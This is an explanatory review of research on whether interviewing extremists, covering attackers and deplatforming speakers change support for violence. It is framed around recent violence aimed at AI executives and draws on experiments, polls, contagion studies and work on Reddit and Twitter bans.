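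Two of the three psychologists had already tested whether the expert should turn up. They ran six online experiments with 1,773 participants in Germany and the United States, five about vaccination and one about climate change. In one experiment, a Mr Miller argued that nobody could expect people to accept a vaccine until it was 100 per cent safe. One group of participants then got no reply to him, and a second got the facts about the vaccine's safety record. A third got an explanation of the trick in his argument, which was to demand a level of safety that no medical product, including aspirin, can meet. A fourth got both replies.

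Participants who heard no reply to the denier had less favourable attitudes to vaccination or climate action, and weaker intentions to act, than those who heard one. Both gaps were about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), which is considerably larger than the effect Bolet and Foos found for their interviews. Correcting the facts and exposing the denier's tricks worked about equally well, and doing both was no better than doing one. Replies did not backfire. American conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines were the most easily swayed by the denier, and they also gained the most from hearing a reply.

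That is a strong argument for an expert to take part if the programme will go ahead anyway. But in most of the experiments the audience still ended up less favourable to vaccination or climate action than before, even when an expert replied. The psychologists therefore made an exception to their advice, saying that experts should refuse if their refusal would lead the organisers to cancel the debate.

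An expert can rarely cancel a programme, but its host always can. Advocates of "debate them" tend to quote the comparison between a reply and an empty chair, which is the expert's choice. The host is choosing between a challenged interview and no interview, and there the two sets of experiments point the same way. Neither found that people who heard the extremist and a good answer ended up better off, by the researchers' standards, than they would have been with no broadcast at all. (There may be other reasons to run the interview, such as learning how the guest thinks. These experiments did not measure them.)

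### What listeners think everyone else thinks

The 2 points of extra perceived support that remained after the challenge are some evidence for a familiar complaint, that a guest gains simply by appearing, whatever the interviewer asks. *The platforming is the point*, Thompson and Sengul's study of interviews with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the politician Marjorie Taylor Greene, sums up that complaint in its title.

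Perceptions of what is normal matter here if people adjust their own conduct to them. The most directly relevant study on violence concerns American party politics. In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) asked Democrats and Republicans how far the other party supported violence. Their guesses were about 3.5 to 5.4 times the true level. Participants who were then shown the real figure next to their own guess supported violence 34 per cent less than those who saw no correction. In a further experiment, participants who saw the correction were 44 per cent less willing to take part in violence, and some of the difference remained a month later.

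These are percentages of an already low level, so the absolute drop was much smaller than it sounds. Still, an easily delivered message that makes people less willing to hurt each other for a month would be worth having. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* reports a similar effect among Jewish and Arab citizens, who became more opposed to violence after learning that the other group overwhelmingly opposed it.

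Later work has made the American finding look fragile. James Druckman, one of its four authors, ran another experiment, and Druckman (2023), *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, reports that the corrections had no effect when participants also received competing information. On a talk show, competing information is normal. If a guest says that everybody he knows is cheering the attackers on and the host replies that almost nobody supports them, the audience hears both claims.

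In *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* (2024), a team that included Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, was more sceptical still. They showed that people's beliefs about the other party change a lot from month to month, which suggests that people don't hold them very firmly. The team also pooled 67 statistical tests from earlier research and judged the evidence for corrections weak. In their own experiments, with 2,846 people, corrections changed what participants believed about the other party but had no consistent effect on their support for violence. However, those corrections concerned the other party's make-up, policies and respect for democratic rules, so the experiments did not directly repeat Mernyk and colleagues' work.

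Voelkel and colleagues (2024) compared 25 short treatments meant to reduce partisan hostility, several of which corrected false beliefs about the other side. Five of the 25 reduced support for partisan violence, by at most 2.8 points. Corrections therefore probably help a little in favourable conditions and not at all in others.

This research also doesn't match the case of a podcast guest. Mernyk and colleagues corrected beliefs about opponents, and people who think the other side is ready to fight have a motive to get ready too. A frightened listener who hears an equally frightened guest learns about his own side. He may conclude that people like him have begun to find violence acceptable, and none of these American experiments tested the effect of that belief. The closest thing to evidence is Moreno-Gama's remark to Mills about how many people had been able to excuse Mangione. He had clearly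 noticed the apparent support for Mangione, but one sentence isn't enough to tell whether it influenced him.

### Three per cent or thirty?

A host who wants to tell listeners that almost nobody supports violence needs an accurate figure, but political scientists have disagreed for years about what it is.

Polls have produced alarming estimates of support for political violence. In the Life in America Survey, the source for *Life events and change in support for political violence*, 32.8 per cent of respondents in 2022 and 25.3 per cent in 2023 thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one political aim on a list. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, argued that such numbers come largely from bad questions and disengaged respondents. The median of the published estimates they collected was 18.5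 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent for their own estimates.

Bored respondents who click at random can inflate measured support for violence because of how researchers scored a widely used question. The question was how far violence by one's own party was justified, with five possible answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". Researchers counted every answer except "not at all" as support, so a person who clicks at random will look like a supporter of violence four times out of five. If 31 per cent of respondents click at random and nobody in the country supports violence, the poll will still show about 25 per cent support (0.31 × 0.8).

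Westwood and colleagues gave people a short news story about an attack, then tested their attention by asking which state it had happened in. In one story, based on real events, a driver hit political opponents with his car. Among readers who remembered the state, 12 per cent said the driver was justified, compared with 38 per cent of those who did not remember it. For a story about a political murder, the figures were 4 per cent and 34 per cent. Of the attentive readers of the murder story, 99 per cent wanted the killer charged.

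Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, whose question this was, did not accept the verdict. In Kalmoe and Mason, *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence*, they replied that their book had already shown how much the answers depend on wording. Support in their own data ran from 1 per cent, for people who admitted to having been physically aggressive in politics, to 80 per cent, for the violence of the American Revolution. They also attacked the memory test. Aggressive people are more likely both to miss a minor detail and to endorse violence, so a researcher who discards everyone who forgot the state may be discarding some of the very people the survey was looking for. (They added that Westwood's team had got the states wrong in its own appendix.)

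Both sides have a point, and the difference between them matters less to an editor than it may seem. Westwood and colleagues calculated that support for violence would be at most 6.86 per cent, even on generous assumptions about inattentive respondents. Kalmoe and Mason agree that only a small minority holds violent views on most questions. Ryan Kennedy, whose research appears in IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), used AI to ask follow-up questions and also found far fewer supporters than ordinary polls had. So a broadcaster who announces that a quarter of the public thinks violence justified is probably wrong, and may help the guest by making violence seem more widely supported.

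Few people support killing, but some acts short of it have more support. In research reported in Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence*, few people wanted the politician they most disliked to be hurt, but nearly 20 per cent approved of sharing that politician's location online. Low support for violence is therefore little reassurance to an AI executive whose home address is circulating.

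The low figures also make an interview's effect on support for violence very hard to detect. Suppose an interview raises the share of people who support killing for a cause from 3 to 4 per cent, an increase of a third. If a researcher plays the interview to 1,000 people and a weather report to another 1,000, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 1.5 points between the groups, so the researcher would most likely report no significant effect.

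### Tucker Carlson and Nick Fuentes

People choose what they listen to in everyday life, so observational cases are weaker evidence than experiments. One recent case does have opinion polls from before and after, though.

On 27 October 2025 Tucker Carlson, a former Fox News host with a large online show, released an interview with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist streamer who denies the Holocaust. Fuentes had once praised Hitler, and nearly every social network had banned him a few years earlier. *Can anyone stop Tucker Carlson?* (Tani, 2025) described the interview as friendly, with Carlson disagreeing at points but mostly listening patiently. That made it close to the unchallenged version in the experiments, but with a far larger audience, which the Washington Post's *Far-right provocateur Nick Fuentes is triggering a MAGA civil war* (2025) put at more than 5 million.

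Politicians and commentators reacted furiously to the interview. Conservative hosts called it "sick" and "simply despicable", according to Wheatley's *Tucker Carlson is facing backlash for interviewing white nationalist Nick Fuentes*. Price and Megerian (2025) reported that it had split the Republican Party and that Trump had brushed the complaints aside.

Voters' opinions of Fuentes barely changed after the interview. Napolitan News Service (2026) polled registered voters about him three times. On 22 October, five days before the interview, 14 per cent viewed him favourably and 33 per cent unfavourably. The figures were 15 and 31 in late November, and 17 and 32 at the end of April 2026. The April poll had a margin of error of 3.1 points, so the 3-point rise in favourable views over six months could be chance. *Those Who Talk Politics Have Alarming Opinions of Politicians* (Napolitan News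 Service, 2025) describes awareness and opinions of Fuentes as "essentially unchanged". In April, 35 per cent of voters still said they had never heard of him.

A national poll is too imprecise to show that the interview did no harm. Even if all five million viewers were American voters, they would be only about one registered voter in thirty. If the interview had turned one viewer in five into an admirer, Fuentes's national rating would have risen by less than a point. The true audience was probably smaller, because platforms typically count about two seconds of playback as a view, as UnHerd noted in a discussion of Carlson's numbers.

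The Washington Post reported in early November 2025 that Fuentes had more than 1 million followers on X, but a single count cannot show how many came from Carlson. The polls also asked whether voters liked Fuentes, which is a different question from whether they agreed with him or thought others did. Bolet and Foos found that liking and agreement can move in opposite directions. After the unchallenged interview, Robinson's reputation fell while agreement with his statements rose.

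So the Carlson interview doesn't contradict the experiments, but it adds little to them. It does show that an interview can set off a big row among commentators with little visible change in public opinion.

### Guests who talk about AI and killing

None of these experiments used a guest who talked about AI. Bolet and Foos see no reason why extremists elsewhere on the political spectrum should affect listeners differently, and many studies of persuasion find that people move slightly towards views they have just heard. This probably holds for AI too, but how far it holds for violence is much less certain.

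Robinson and Cottrell argued about immigration, and between a third and a half of the people who heard only the weather already agreed with their statements. The shift was about as large in Britain as in Australia, where more people agreed to begin with. The experiments don't show whether a guest who says that AI executives deserve to die would also shift opinion by 4 points. Support for that view starts at perhaps 3 per cent, so the same shift would more than double the number of supporters, and most people object much more firmly to murder than to a travel ban.

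A guest of this kind also claims both that AI may kill everybody or take people's livelihoods, which many peaceful people believe, and that violence is therefore justified. An unchallenged interview could easily persuade listeners of the first claim without persuading them of the second. Whether that counts as harm depends on whether the fear is well founded, and the comparison with Robinson's false crime statistics fails on this point. In his published interview, for example, Moreno-Gama argued at length that AI is dangerous and should be regulated, with little resistance from Mills, and offered "no comment" on violence. If the interview changed listeners' views at all, it most likely made them more favourable to regulating AI.

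The kind of challenge that worked on Robinson may not work here. Asking for a source is a good reply to an invented statistic, but nobody can look up whether AI will cause human extinction, and a moral claim has no source. The psychologists' other method, explaining the trick in an argument, looks more promising because the case for violence often rests on a false choice between killing someone and letting everyone die. But they tested it on vaccines and climate change, where scientists broadly agree.

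The listeners differ as well. Survation's volunteers represented the whole country and heard a clip because it was part of a survey. People who subscribe to a podcast about extinction are usually worried already, and they may trust its host after dozens of episodes. In the Sky News data, the interview seemed to work better on people with authoritarian attitudes, who were closer to the activists' views to begin with, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. A two-and-a-half-minute clip is also a poor stand-in for Kirchner's hour and a quarter.

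An obscure guest can gain admirers as well as critics even when the average listener is unimpressed. This finding probably carries over better than the rest, because Moreno-Gama and Kirchner were as obscure as Cottrell when they went on air.

Average effects don't measure the risk of the worst outcome, a copycat attack, because an executive's safety depends on the rare listener who might act. If exactly one of a programme's 100,000 listeners were dangerous, a survey of 5,000 of them would have a one in twenty chance of including that person. Bolet and Foos recruited about 5,000 people in each country.

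## Does publicity for attackers lead to more attacks?

Surveys miss the rare person who turns to violence, so researchers use attack records to test whether attacks become more frequent after heavy news coverage of an earlier one. A rise caused by publicity is called contagion. There is good evidence of contagion for suicide and some for terrorism and racist violence, but researchers have long disagreed about mass shootings. Nobody has measured it for interviews or for violence over AI.

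### How publicity could produce imitators

Many mass shooters have admitted wanting fame and have contacted news organisations themselves, according to the criminologists Adam Lankford and Eric Madfis, quoted in Undark's *Media Coverage of Mass Shootings* (2018). PsyPost's *Study finds fame-seeking mass shooters tend to receive more media attention* (2019) reports that The New York Times mentioned about 96 per cent of the mass shooters who had sought fame and about 74 per cent of the rest. Fame-seekers also kill more people, which may explain the extra coverage. Either way, a would-be killer who studies the coverage will see that attackers who seek fame usually get attention.

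Publicity can also teach people how to carry out an attack. Ray Surette, who studies copycat crime, found that a minority of prisoners remember trying a crime they had seen depicted, and that they usually borrowed a technique. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a recent paper on psychosis and killing, summarises Surette's conclusion that copying is more common in theft and similar crimes than in violence that expresses rage. Instructions can help a thief, but few people want to kill in the first place. If that is right, detailed reporting of methods may matter more for sabotage of a data centre than for an attack on a person.

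Finally, coverage can suggest that the public approves. Someone who already thinks an attack would be justified may see from the reaction to another attack that thousands of people agree. This impression can also come from people other than journalists. *Digital Aftershocks* (2025), from the NYU Center for Business and Human Rights, describes how extremist groups of several ideologies use high-profile attacks to recruit, justify themselves and call for retaliation.

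An editor who leaves out an attacker's name reduces the reward but not the instruction. Cutting the method does nothing about the applause.

### Do attacks come in clusters?

If one attack helps to cause another, attacks should bunch together in time. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, looked for this pattern in American records. They had 232 mass killings (four or more dead) from 2006 to 2013, of which 176 involved guns, and 188 school shootings from 1998 to 2013. Their model adds two things together to get the number of attacks to expect on a given day:

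expected attacks = baseline + N × (the share of earlier attacks' influence that falls on that day)

The baseline is a running average, so a slow rise in shootings does not count as contagion. N is the number of new attacks that each attack triggers. An attack's influence is strongest immediately afterward and then fades. The researchers found the values that best fit the records and checked whether a model with no contagion (N = 0) fit nearly as well.

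For mass killings with guns, N, the average number of further attacks that each attack prompts, was estimated at 0.30, with a plausible range from 0.12 to 0.56. Taken literally, this means that earlier killings prompted about 50 of the 176. The influence lasted 13 days on average, with about half of the extra risk in the first nine days. For school shootings, N was 0.22.

Towers and colleagues measured when attacks happened, though, not how much coverage they got. Their case for the media's role is indirect. Attacks close together in time were not unusually close geographically, as one would expect if national news spread the influence. They also found no significant contagion among shootings that killed three people or fewer, which they thought might be too common to cause a sensation. That second argument is weak. The contagion estimate for these smaller shootings was 0.28, almost the same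 as for mass killings, but it missed statistical significance because it was more uncertain.

James Alan Fox, a criminologist at Northeastern University, told The Trace (2023) that shootings can cluster without contagion because outside forces, such as economic conditions, can affect many people at once. He added that school shootings only happen when schools are open. Towers and colleagues accounted for the school calendar, but a running average can't remove every shared cause that lasts only a few weeks.

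Later tests have often found less contagion. According to *When severe violence becomes a script*, Lankford and Tomek used a different definition and model and found no clustering beyond chance. In *The Contagion of Mass Shootings*, Fox, Sanders and colleagues (2021) modelled shootings and news coverage together. Shootings strongly increased coverage, but coverage had little short-term effect on later shootings. The results appeared to rule out strong contagion of the kind the 2015 model describes.

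Lankford is also one of the best-known advocates of withholding killers' names, and his two positions are compatible. A clustering study can only detect imitators who act within weeks. It would miss a teenager who copies the 1999 Columbine school shooting after reading about it for years. So the null results count against a wave of attacks after each big story, but not against the claim that publicity has shaped particular killers.

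### Disasters that push attacks out of the news

Comparing heavily covered attacks with lightly covered ones will not settle whether publicity leads to more attacks. A bombing during a civil war may get more coverage and be followed by more bombings because of the war. Ideally, a researcher would choose at random which attacks made the news. Jetter (2017), in *The effect of media attention on terrorism*, found something that works a little like random selection.

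Michael Jetter, an economist at the University of Western Australia, studied 61,132 days on which a country outside the United States suffered a terrorist attack between 1970 and 2012. For each, he counted the New York Times articles that mentioned the country and subtracted the country's daily average. He then identified the days when a natural disaster had struck the United States. A storm in Tennessee takes up space in the paper but has no obvious connection with what a group in Iraq does the next week. If attacks that coincide with American disasters lead to fewer further attacks, the reduced coverage is the likely reason.

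He first confirmed that disasters crowd out news coverage of terrorism. An attacked country got 1.03 more articles than usual on ordinary days, but only 0.37 more on disaster days. He then counted attacks in the same country over the following week, which averaged 5.04 after ordinary days and 3.84 after disaster days.

Some of that gap arose because the two sets of days differed in other ways, such as which countries were attacked. After adjusting for country, type of attack, recent violence and time of year, Jetter estimated that a disaster cut coverage by 0.36 articles and later attacks by almost 0.5. If disasters affect later attacks only through coverage, dividing the second number by the first (roughly 0.5 ÷ 0.36) gives the effect of one article, which is about 1.4 more attacks in the following week, or three more deaths.

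Jetter's method fails if terrorists plan around American storms or if disasters affect them in some other way. He found no drop in attacks on disaster days or the days just before them. By contrast, attacks worldwide fell from 7.9 a day to 6.4 during football World Cups, whose dates are known in advance. He also checked whether groups merely postponed attacks until a quieter news day, and found no compensating rise over the following two months.

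There are still reasons for caution. An ordinary regression, without the disasters, found no reliable link between coverage and later attacks, and its estimate implies more than 20 articles for each extra attack. Jetter argues that problems such as tighter security after a much-publicised attack can hide the true effect. That is possible, but the true effect would then have to be more than 25 times the regression's estimate. The result also depends on the 2.5 per cent of attack days that coincided with a disaster. The study uses an article in one American newspaper as a proxy for worldwide attention, so it does not show that a single story about an attacker causes three deaths. The data come from places such as Iraq, Colombia and Northern Ireland, where organised groups could attack again within days, which is a different situation from that of a lone man who is frightened of AI.

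Jetter and Walker applied the same method to the United States in *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings* (2018). For 1,205 days between 2013 and 2016, they measured how much of ABC's evening news was about shootings. As the unrelated news, they used worldwide deaths from extreme temperatures and wildfires. They concluded that an average amount of coverage caused about three mass shootings in the following week, more than half of all mass shootings in the period.

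That is hard to believe, because their database included any incident in which at least four people were shot. These incidents killed little more than one person each on average, so most were far less deadly than the massacres that fill a news bulletin. Their summary figures also imply that most of the disaster deaths fell on a dozen days at most, so much depends on a few unusual weeks, although they report that the result held when they allowed for such outliers.

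The published version, *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (2022), covers 2006 to 2017 and uses disasters in countries where many American emigrants live. It also looks at much rarer events, with mass shootings on only 265 of the 4,383 days, according to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2022). The effect was still large and positive, which answers part of the objection about definitions but directly conflicts with Fox and colleagues. Both teams used respectable methods, and neither has persuaded the other side. Coverage seems likely to encourage some attacks, but the effect could be anywhere from very small to alarmingly large.

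### Attacks on immigrants in Germany

A wave of attacks on asylum seekers and other immigrants followed German reunification in 1990 and peaked in 1992. Koopmans and Olzak (2004), in *Discursive opportunities and the evolution of right-wing violence in Germany*, examined whether public debate had helped to steer the violence. They looked at its visibility (how much coverage it got), its resonance (how much public reaction it provoked) and its legitimacy (how favourable those reactions were). All three affected how often attackers targeted particular groups.

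*The Diffusion of Ethnic Violence in Germany* (Braun and Koopmans, 2008) followed 687 attacks in 444 German counties day by day from 1990 to 1995. For each attack elsewhere in the country during the previous week, the chance of one in a given county rose by about 4 per cent. Attacks spread faster when more of the previous month's violence had made the front page or appeared with a photograph, even after the researchers accounted for its severity.

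They also found that violence spread most easily between counties with similar politics, economies and shares of immigrants. After they accounted for these similarities, distance no longer mattered. People apparently copy those they see as like themselves. This finding is uncomfortable for a podcast about extinction, because frightened young listeners will recognize themselves in a frightened young guest.

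One weakness is that newspapers supplied both the count of attacks and the measure of coverage. When editors are interested in racist violence, they print more of the minor incidents, which could look like contagion. Braun and Koopmans checked their yearly totals against police figures and found a close match (a correlation of 0.82), but a yearly match cannot rule out distortion week to week. Wahlström and Törnberg (2021), in *Social Media Mechanisms for Right-Wing Political Violence in the 21st Century*, add that the German research dates from before social media. Newspaper readers in the 1990s had little idea how many strangers approved of an attack, but people can now see approval in online comments.

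Another result is relevant to PauseAI's argument that peaceful movements give angry people an alternative. Counties where the far right won a larger share of the vote had less violence, about 30 per cent less for each extra percentage point. Braun and Koopmans think extremists with some political power had less reason to use force. But a campaign group with a chat server offers much less power than a party in parliament.

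### Suicide

Suicide is common enough to study statistically, and researchers have studied its media coverage for decades. The copycat effect is called the Werther effect after Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero kills himself. People blamed the novel for a series of deaths after it was published in 1774.

The best summary of research on media reports of suicide is a review that Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues published in the BMJ in 2020. In the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides rose by 13 per cent. When the reports gave the method, suicides by that method rose by 30 per cent. General reporting about suicide had no detectable effect. These are associations, and grief for the celebrity may explain part of the rise, but it is hard to see why grief alone would favour one method.

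People already in crisis may not be the only ones affected. After the actor Robin Williams died in 2014, a model in *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* pointed to a threefold rise in the rate at which awareness of such deaths moved people from thinking about suicide to dying by it. The corresponding rate for people who had not been thinking about suicide, which governs how many begin to, rose more than a thousandfold. (This is a change in one term of a model that fits deaths and calls to a crisis line. It does not mean a thousand times as many people.)

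Coverage of suicidal people can also have a protective effect. Researchers named it after Papageno, a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is about to kill himself when three boys remind him of another way out. In a 2010 study of 497 Austrian press articles, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides tended to fall after stories about people who had thought of suicide but not acted on it, and to rise after repeated reports of the same suicide. Later experiments, which randomly assigned people to read or watch stories of recovery, found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable participants but could not show a reduction in deaths.

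Two articles of the same length, about the same subject and for the same readers, can have opposite effects, one making attacks more likely and the other less likely. Economists' studies of terrorism and shootings count articles or airtime, so they average the harmful stories with the harmless ones and any that help. Because the effect depends on how a story is told, a programme has choices other than silence.

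Better reporting may save lives too. In 1987, Vienna's newspapers agreed to tone down their reports of suicides on the city's underground. Suicides and attempts there fell by more than 80 per cent between the first and second halves of that year and stayed low afterwards. This was one city and the numbers were small, but there is no comparable evidence for the reporting of attacks.

The comparison with suicide is limited because a suicidal person mostly intends harm to themselves, often in a crisis that passes, while an attacker may believe he is saving the world and plan for months. The finding about method is probably the one that best carries over to attackers, since it requires only someone who already wants to act but lacks a plan.

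### Withholding names and faces

In *Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, But Report Everything Else* (2018), Lankford and Madfis asked the media to stop publishing the names and pictures of mass killers, including those from the past, and to report everything else in as much detail as they liked. They reasoned that if some people kill to become famous, news organisations can deny them that fame at little loss to the public, because a killer's name doesn't help explain why an attack happened or how someone could have stopped it.

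No Notoriety, a campaign founded by the parents of a man killed in the 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado, makes an exception for suspects who are still at large. That exception matters here because Stop AI had to name Sam Kirchner when he disappeared. A warning about an unnamed man would have been useless to a security guard.

The proposal deals only with the reward. "Everything else" could include the method and a long account of the killer's beliefs, and the evidence on suicide suggests that the method is the most dangerous detail. The proposal also does little about attackers who care more about a cause than about themselves. Someone who wants the world to hear that AI will kill everybody may be content to stay anonymous as long as the press prints the argument.

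In March 2019 a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast part of the attack live and left a long document. That May the country's main news organisations (RNZ, TVNZ, Stuff, NZME and MediaWorks) agreed to restrict coverage of his ideas during his trial, but they did not promise to leave out his name. They would limit coverage of statements that championed white supremacist or terrorist ideology, as far as open justice allowed. They also agreed not to report the contents of his document, to blur any symbols or hand signs he made in court, and to send experienced staff.

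The gunman pleaded guilty in March 2020, so there was no trial, and he chose not to speak at his sentencing that August. The agreement showed that competing news organizations can settle on common rules and still report on a court case, which some journalists had doubted. It does not show whether the rules prevented an attack, because there is no comparable case in which the press behaved differently. The evidence from abroad is discouraging, because the men who attacked a synagogue in Poway, California, a shop in El Paso, Texas, and a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, all cited the Christchurch killer in their writings. His document and video were circulating online, so they could learn about him without New Zealand newspapers.

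Nobody has tested whether withholding attackers' names reduces attacks. Few outlets follow the policy consistently, others usually publish the name within hours, and massacres are rare enough that a real improvement could take many years to show. A newsroom could reasonably adopt the policy because it has few downsides and might help, but that isn't evidence that it works.

### Praise for the accused in the Altman case

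Within days of the attack on Sam Altman's home, many people online applauded Daniel Moreno-Gama, who denies the charges. Roytburg (2026), in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, reported for Fortune that most comments under Instagram and TikTok posts about the attack were supportive. Some users demanded his release, and others called for another attack. Altman had published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping to deter another attacker.

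In Koopmans and Olzak's terms, these comments give the attack legitimacy, and they could encourage a person who is already considering violence. But they are poor evidence of public opinion. People who are horrified seldom comment on videos, nobody can tell how many of the accounts were serious, and in the better polls very few Americans support killing. Roytburg also did not count the comments. A reporter who quotes four of them under a headline about a generation may make a few thousand people who were joking look like a movement, and imitators might act on that impression of approval. Andy Mills took a similar risk with the Reddit posts in his episode.

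Careless reporting can also make unrelated incidents look like copycat attacks. The Fortune article followed Altman's plea with "To no avail" and then described the shooting near his property two days after the fire. This wording suggested a copycat attack, although the article added that nobody yet knew whether the shooting was targeted. OpenAI has since said that it was unrelated.

The timing of the two April incidents proves just as little about contagion. Gunfire hit Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis four days before the fire in San Francisco. If two attacks happened at random times in a year, the chance that they would fall within four days of each other would be about 2 per cent. With ten incidents in the year, the chance that at least one pair would be that close is about 65 per cent. The probability therefore depends on how many threats, fires and broken windows people count, and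 they usually decide that after noticing the pair. There is also no public sign that the San Francisco suspect had heard of Gibson.

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher at the Royal Military College of Canada, suggested in CTC Sentinel (2026) that an old pattern of violence against new technologies may be starting to recur, though his framework does not predict how much violence there will be, or when. He adds that discontent is more likely to turn into violence when there is a named person to blame. Coverage of the Altman case has repeatedly named such a person, and a rule against naming attackers does not protect the people they blame.

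If the lesson from suicide reporting holds here, the most useful guest would be someone who had the same fear, considered violence and decided against it. Nobody has tested such a broadcast. Choosing the guest would also be hard, because Longview's January interview might have passed for that kind of story if Longview had released it before the attack.

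## What happens when extremists are removed from platforms?

Deplatforming a speaker is a stronger measure than leaving an attacker's name out of the news to reduce publicity. Researchers have studied deplatforming closely, mostly on Reddit (a site made up of thousands of discussion forums) and Twitter, now X. They studied racists, conspiracy theorists and people at the political extremes, rather than people who fear AI.

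Arguments about whether bans "work" often go wrong because a ban can change four things, and evidence about one of them says little about the others:

- the speaker's reach, meaning how many people see, search for or talk about them
- hostility on the service that imposed the ban
- hostility on the services that banned users move to
- harm offline, such as threats, assaults and killings

A company can easily measure hostility on its own service. Outside researchers could too, when Reddit and Twitter let them download posts in bulk. Following the same people to another site is much harder. Violence is so rare that few researchers have tried to link it to a ban.

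### The speaker's reach

Between 2016 and 2018 Twitter banned Alex Jones, who had claimed that the Sandy Hook school massacre was staged, the far-right commentator Milo Yiannopoulos, and Owen Benjamin, a comedian who spread antisemitic conspiracy theories. Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, collected 49 million tweets from the six months before and after each ban. Tweets that mentioned the men fell by about 92 per cent on average. Mentions of comparable figures who kept their accounts, such as the commentator Steven Crowder, barely changed. Jones had predicted that a ban would make him stronger, and on Twitter it did not. (Part of the fall came from people no longer mentioning the men's account names.)

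The three men's ideas lasted better. Of 20 phrases associated with the men, 13 became less common after the bans, including "Sandy Hook". Others became more common, such as a hashtag for the theory that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals.

Fewer mentions on Twitter could mean that the conversation had moved elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* by measuring Google searches and visits to Wikipedia pages, which don't depend on the network a speaker is using. They examined 165 bans of 101 influencers on various platforms, and compared each banned influencer with others who were banned later. If interest in the two groups had been following the same path, any gap that opened after the ban is a fair estimate of its effect. After a year, searches were 63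 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, with a plausible range of 46 to 75 per cent, and Wikipedia visits were 43 per cent lower.

Companies often ban people during a scandal, when curiosity about them is highest and likely to fade anyway. The comparison with other influencers may not fully correct for this, because their scandals happened at different times. Still, the drop is large, and it appears in two measures of activity that the banned person's fans can't easily move elsewhere.

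Temporary bans also reduced attention, which is some evidence about what happens when a platform lets a person back. X offers a larger but messier test. Elon Musk restored thousands of banned accounts after buying the company in October 2022. Daniel Hickey and colleagues reported in 2025 that the rate of hate speech on the site was about 50 per cent higher in the months after the purchase than before it. But Musk had also dismissed many of the staff who enforced the rules, so the study can't show how much of the rise came from restored accounts. X let Nick Fuentes back in 2024, but nobody knows how large his following would be if he had never been banned.

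Bans can also reduce the spread of the speakers' content. Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* covered a 2024 study of the removals by Stefan McCabe (not the McCabe who examined AI and terrorism) and colleagues, who followed more than 500,000 Twitter users. The banned accounts' misinformation disappeared with them, and misinformation also fell among people who had followed them. The researchers could not say how much of this the bans had caused, because the riot happened at the same time and many of the worst offenders whom Twitter had not banned then left voluntarily.

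### Hostility on the service that acts

In June 2015 Reddit closed a forum with more than 150,000 subscribers that existed to mock fat people, and in August it closed a racist forum with about 20,000. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) listed hateful words typical of the two forums and matched each of about 25,500 regular users with a similar person who had not posted in either.

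After the ban, users who stayed on Reddit cut their use of the hateful words by at least 80 per cent. About 21 per cent of the fat-shaming forum's users stopped posting, twice the rate among matched users. Hateful language did not rise significantly in the forums that took in the displaced users. The researchers concluded that the ban had worked for Reddit but might have moved the behaviour to other sites.

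The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how much people changed. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (2026), by the University of Warwick economists Di Lizia and Shevchenko, points out that the earlier study counted posts inside the forums that Reddit then closed. A user who posted slurs only in one of those forums would have shown a 100 per cent fall without changing how they talked anywhere else.

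In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 more forums in the so-called Great Ban. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) followed 16,828 regular users of 15 popular forums among them for seven months before and after, looking only at their comments elsewhere on Reddit. A program scored each comment from 0 to 1 for toxicity, roughly how rude or hateful a reader would find it. The 15.6 per cent of users who never posted again had been more toxic than the rest. Among those who stayed, the typical score fell 6.6 per cent, from 0.137 to 0.128.

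People often cite the same study to claim that bans make some people much worse. About 5 per cent of users (some 700 people) raised their score by more than 0.1, which the researchers describe as an increase of more than 70 per cent relative to the typical user's score before the ban.

That finding is weaker than it sounds because the study had no comparison group, and people's scores vary from one half-year to the next anyway. Very large rises also outweighed very large falls, but this is partly because scores cannot go below zero. A typical user at 0.137 cannot fall by 0.25 but can rise by that much.

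A follow-up, *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024), used a comparison group from three large ordinary forums and estimated that toxicity fell by 4.1 per cent on average. Again, about 5 per cent of users became much more toxic. Most of them did not post more than before, and they did not get more responses from other users, so relatively few people are likely to have noticed.

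Di Lizia and Shevchenko studied the same ban using nearly every public comment on Reddit in 2020, more than 2 billion. They counted slurs because programs that score toxicity also give high scores to ordinary swearing. People who had posted in the closed forums used about 20 per cent fewer slurs in the rest of Reddit afterwards. Most of that drop remained when the economists compared them with other people in the same discussion, so a move to politer forums does not explain most of it. The change took about ten weeks to level off. The economists think that users had been carrying the habits of the closed forums into other conversations and gradually lost them.

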